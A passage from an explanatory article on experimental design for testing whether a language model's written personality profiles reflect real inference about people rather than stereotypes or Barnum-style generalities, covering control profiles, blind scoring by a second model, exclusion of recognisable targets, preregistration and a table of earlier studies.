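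The researcher can conclude that the model inferred something about these people from their messages. But a difference of 6 points is only about one more correct answer in every 20. If the acquaintances got 70% right, the model was less accurate than they were. The teacher can't use these averages to work out which of her ten statements to believe.

Now suppose the real profile had scored 55%, with every rating unchanged. It would no longer have a lead over the demographic profile, so the researcher would have no evidence that it captured anything beyond stereotypes, even though the targets would have been just as pleased with it.

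### Remaining choices

Targets should rate statements one at a time, because one or two stunningly accurate statements may lead people to accept all the others, according to a suggestion cited by Dickson and Kelly. The researcher can shuffle together the statements from the four unrecognisable profiles, then average the ratings for each profile. Targets rate each statement separately for accuracy and individuality, because people can accept a description without thinking it special to them.

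The researcher should also generate each real profile five times, but decide beforehand to use the first version in the main analysis, because choosing the best version afterwards would inflate the result. The other versions show which statements recur. If statements that appear in all five versions are true more often than those that appear in only one, a chatbot could use repetition to decide what to leave out. Park and colleagues also repeated some of their simulations and used the agreement between runs to correct their correlations for instability.

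The study must exclude anyone the model may have learned about in training. The researcher can exclude people who have published much under their own name, then ask the model in a separate session who wrote each text and drop any target it identifies. This check can miss authors the model learned about but doesn't name, and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* acknowledges that nobody can verify that material is absent from a model's training data. Private messages are therefore safer than public posts.

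With 200 targets and five profiles each, the scorers have to answer 20,000 questions, so a researcher may want to use a language model instead. It should come from a different company than the model that wrote the profiles. Su and colleagues chose a Claude model to check GPT-5's work because language models tend to favour output from their own family. They also had an OpenAI model repeat the labelling.

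A language model may also fill gaps in a profile with its own assumptions. *Stories of Your Life as Others* tested its scorers for default assumptions by having them score life stories written without any personality information. Here, the generic profile can show what the model assumes by default.

People still need to check a sample of the language model's answers. If the model also classifies statements by whether the target's text supports them, the checkers need to take the most care in separating reasonable inferences from stereotypes. In Sun and colleagues' blind check, 29 of the 41 disagreements between person and model were between neighbouring categories.

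Finally, the researcher registers the analysis before collecting data. Four controls and three measures allow 12 comparisons. If the real profile had no advantage and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The researcher can avoid this risk by naming the held-back questions as the main measure and claiming inference only if the real profile beats all four controls on it. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because the claim fails if any one of the four comparisons fails. The registration should also state which participants to exclude and how to treat blank answers.

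### Which studies have used these controls

| Study | What it tested | Controls it used |
|---|---|---|
| Carlson | Astrologers' readings | Other people's readings; partners who judged the same readings; a questionnaire profile to check whether people can recognise themselves |
| *Science versus the stars* | Astrological summaries | A bogus summary; a questionnaire profile, as in Carlson's test |
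| Vaccaro and colleagues | Pupils' learning preferences | An unlabelled profile with the opposite preferences |
| Sguerra and colleagues | Musical taste profiles | Unlabelled profiles of other people |
| Lee | Fictitious predictions | Random assignment to favourable or unfavourable versions |
| *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* | Communication profiles | Self-ratings first; unlabelled replies written without a profile |
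| *Stories of Your Life as Others* | Life stories based on questionnaires | Removal of biographical facts; a search for copied questionnaire items; stories without personality data |
| Park and colleagues | Predicted survey answers | Demographic facts alone; removal of overlapping questions; repeated runs; registration of the core analyses |
| Su and colleagues | Predicted decisions | No information about the person; the most common answer; blind scoring; five comparisons fixed in advance |
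| Sun and colleagues | Claims about invented people | A language-model scorer, with a blind check by a person |

No published study appears to have compared a language model's real profiles with all four controls. The closest older experiment is probably Harris and Greene's 1984 study, which compared real questionnaire profiles with generic and reversed ones. Park and colleagues come closest among recent studies, but they tested predicted answers instead of written profiles. They also added several comparisons after registering the study, including the one that combined interviews with survey answers.
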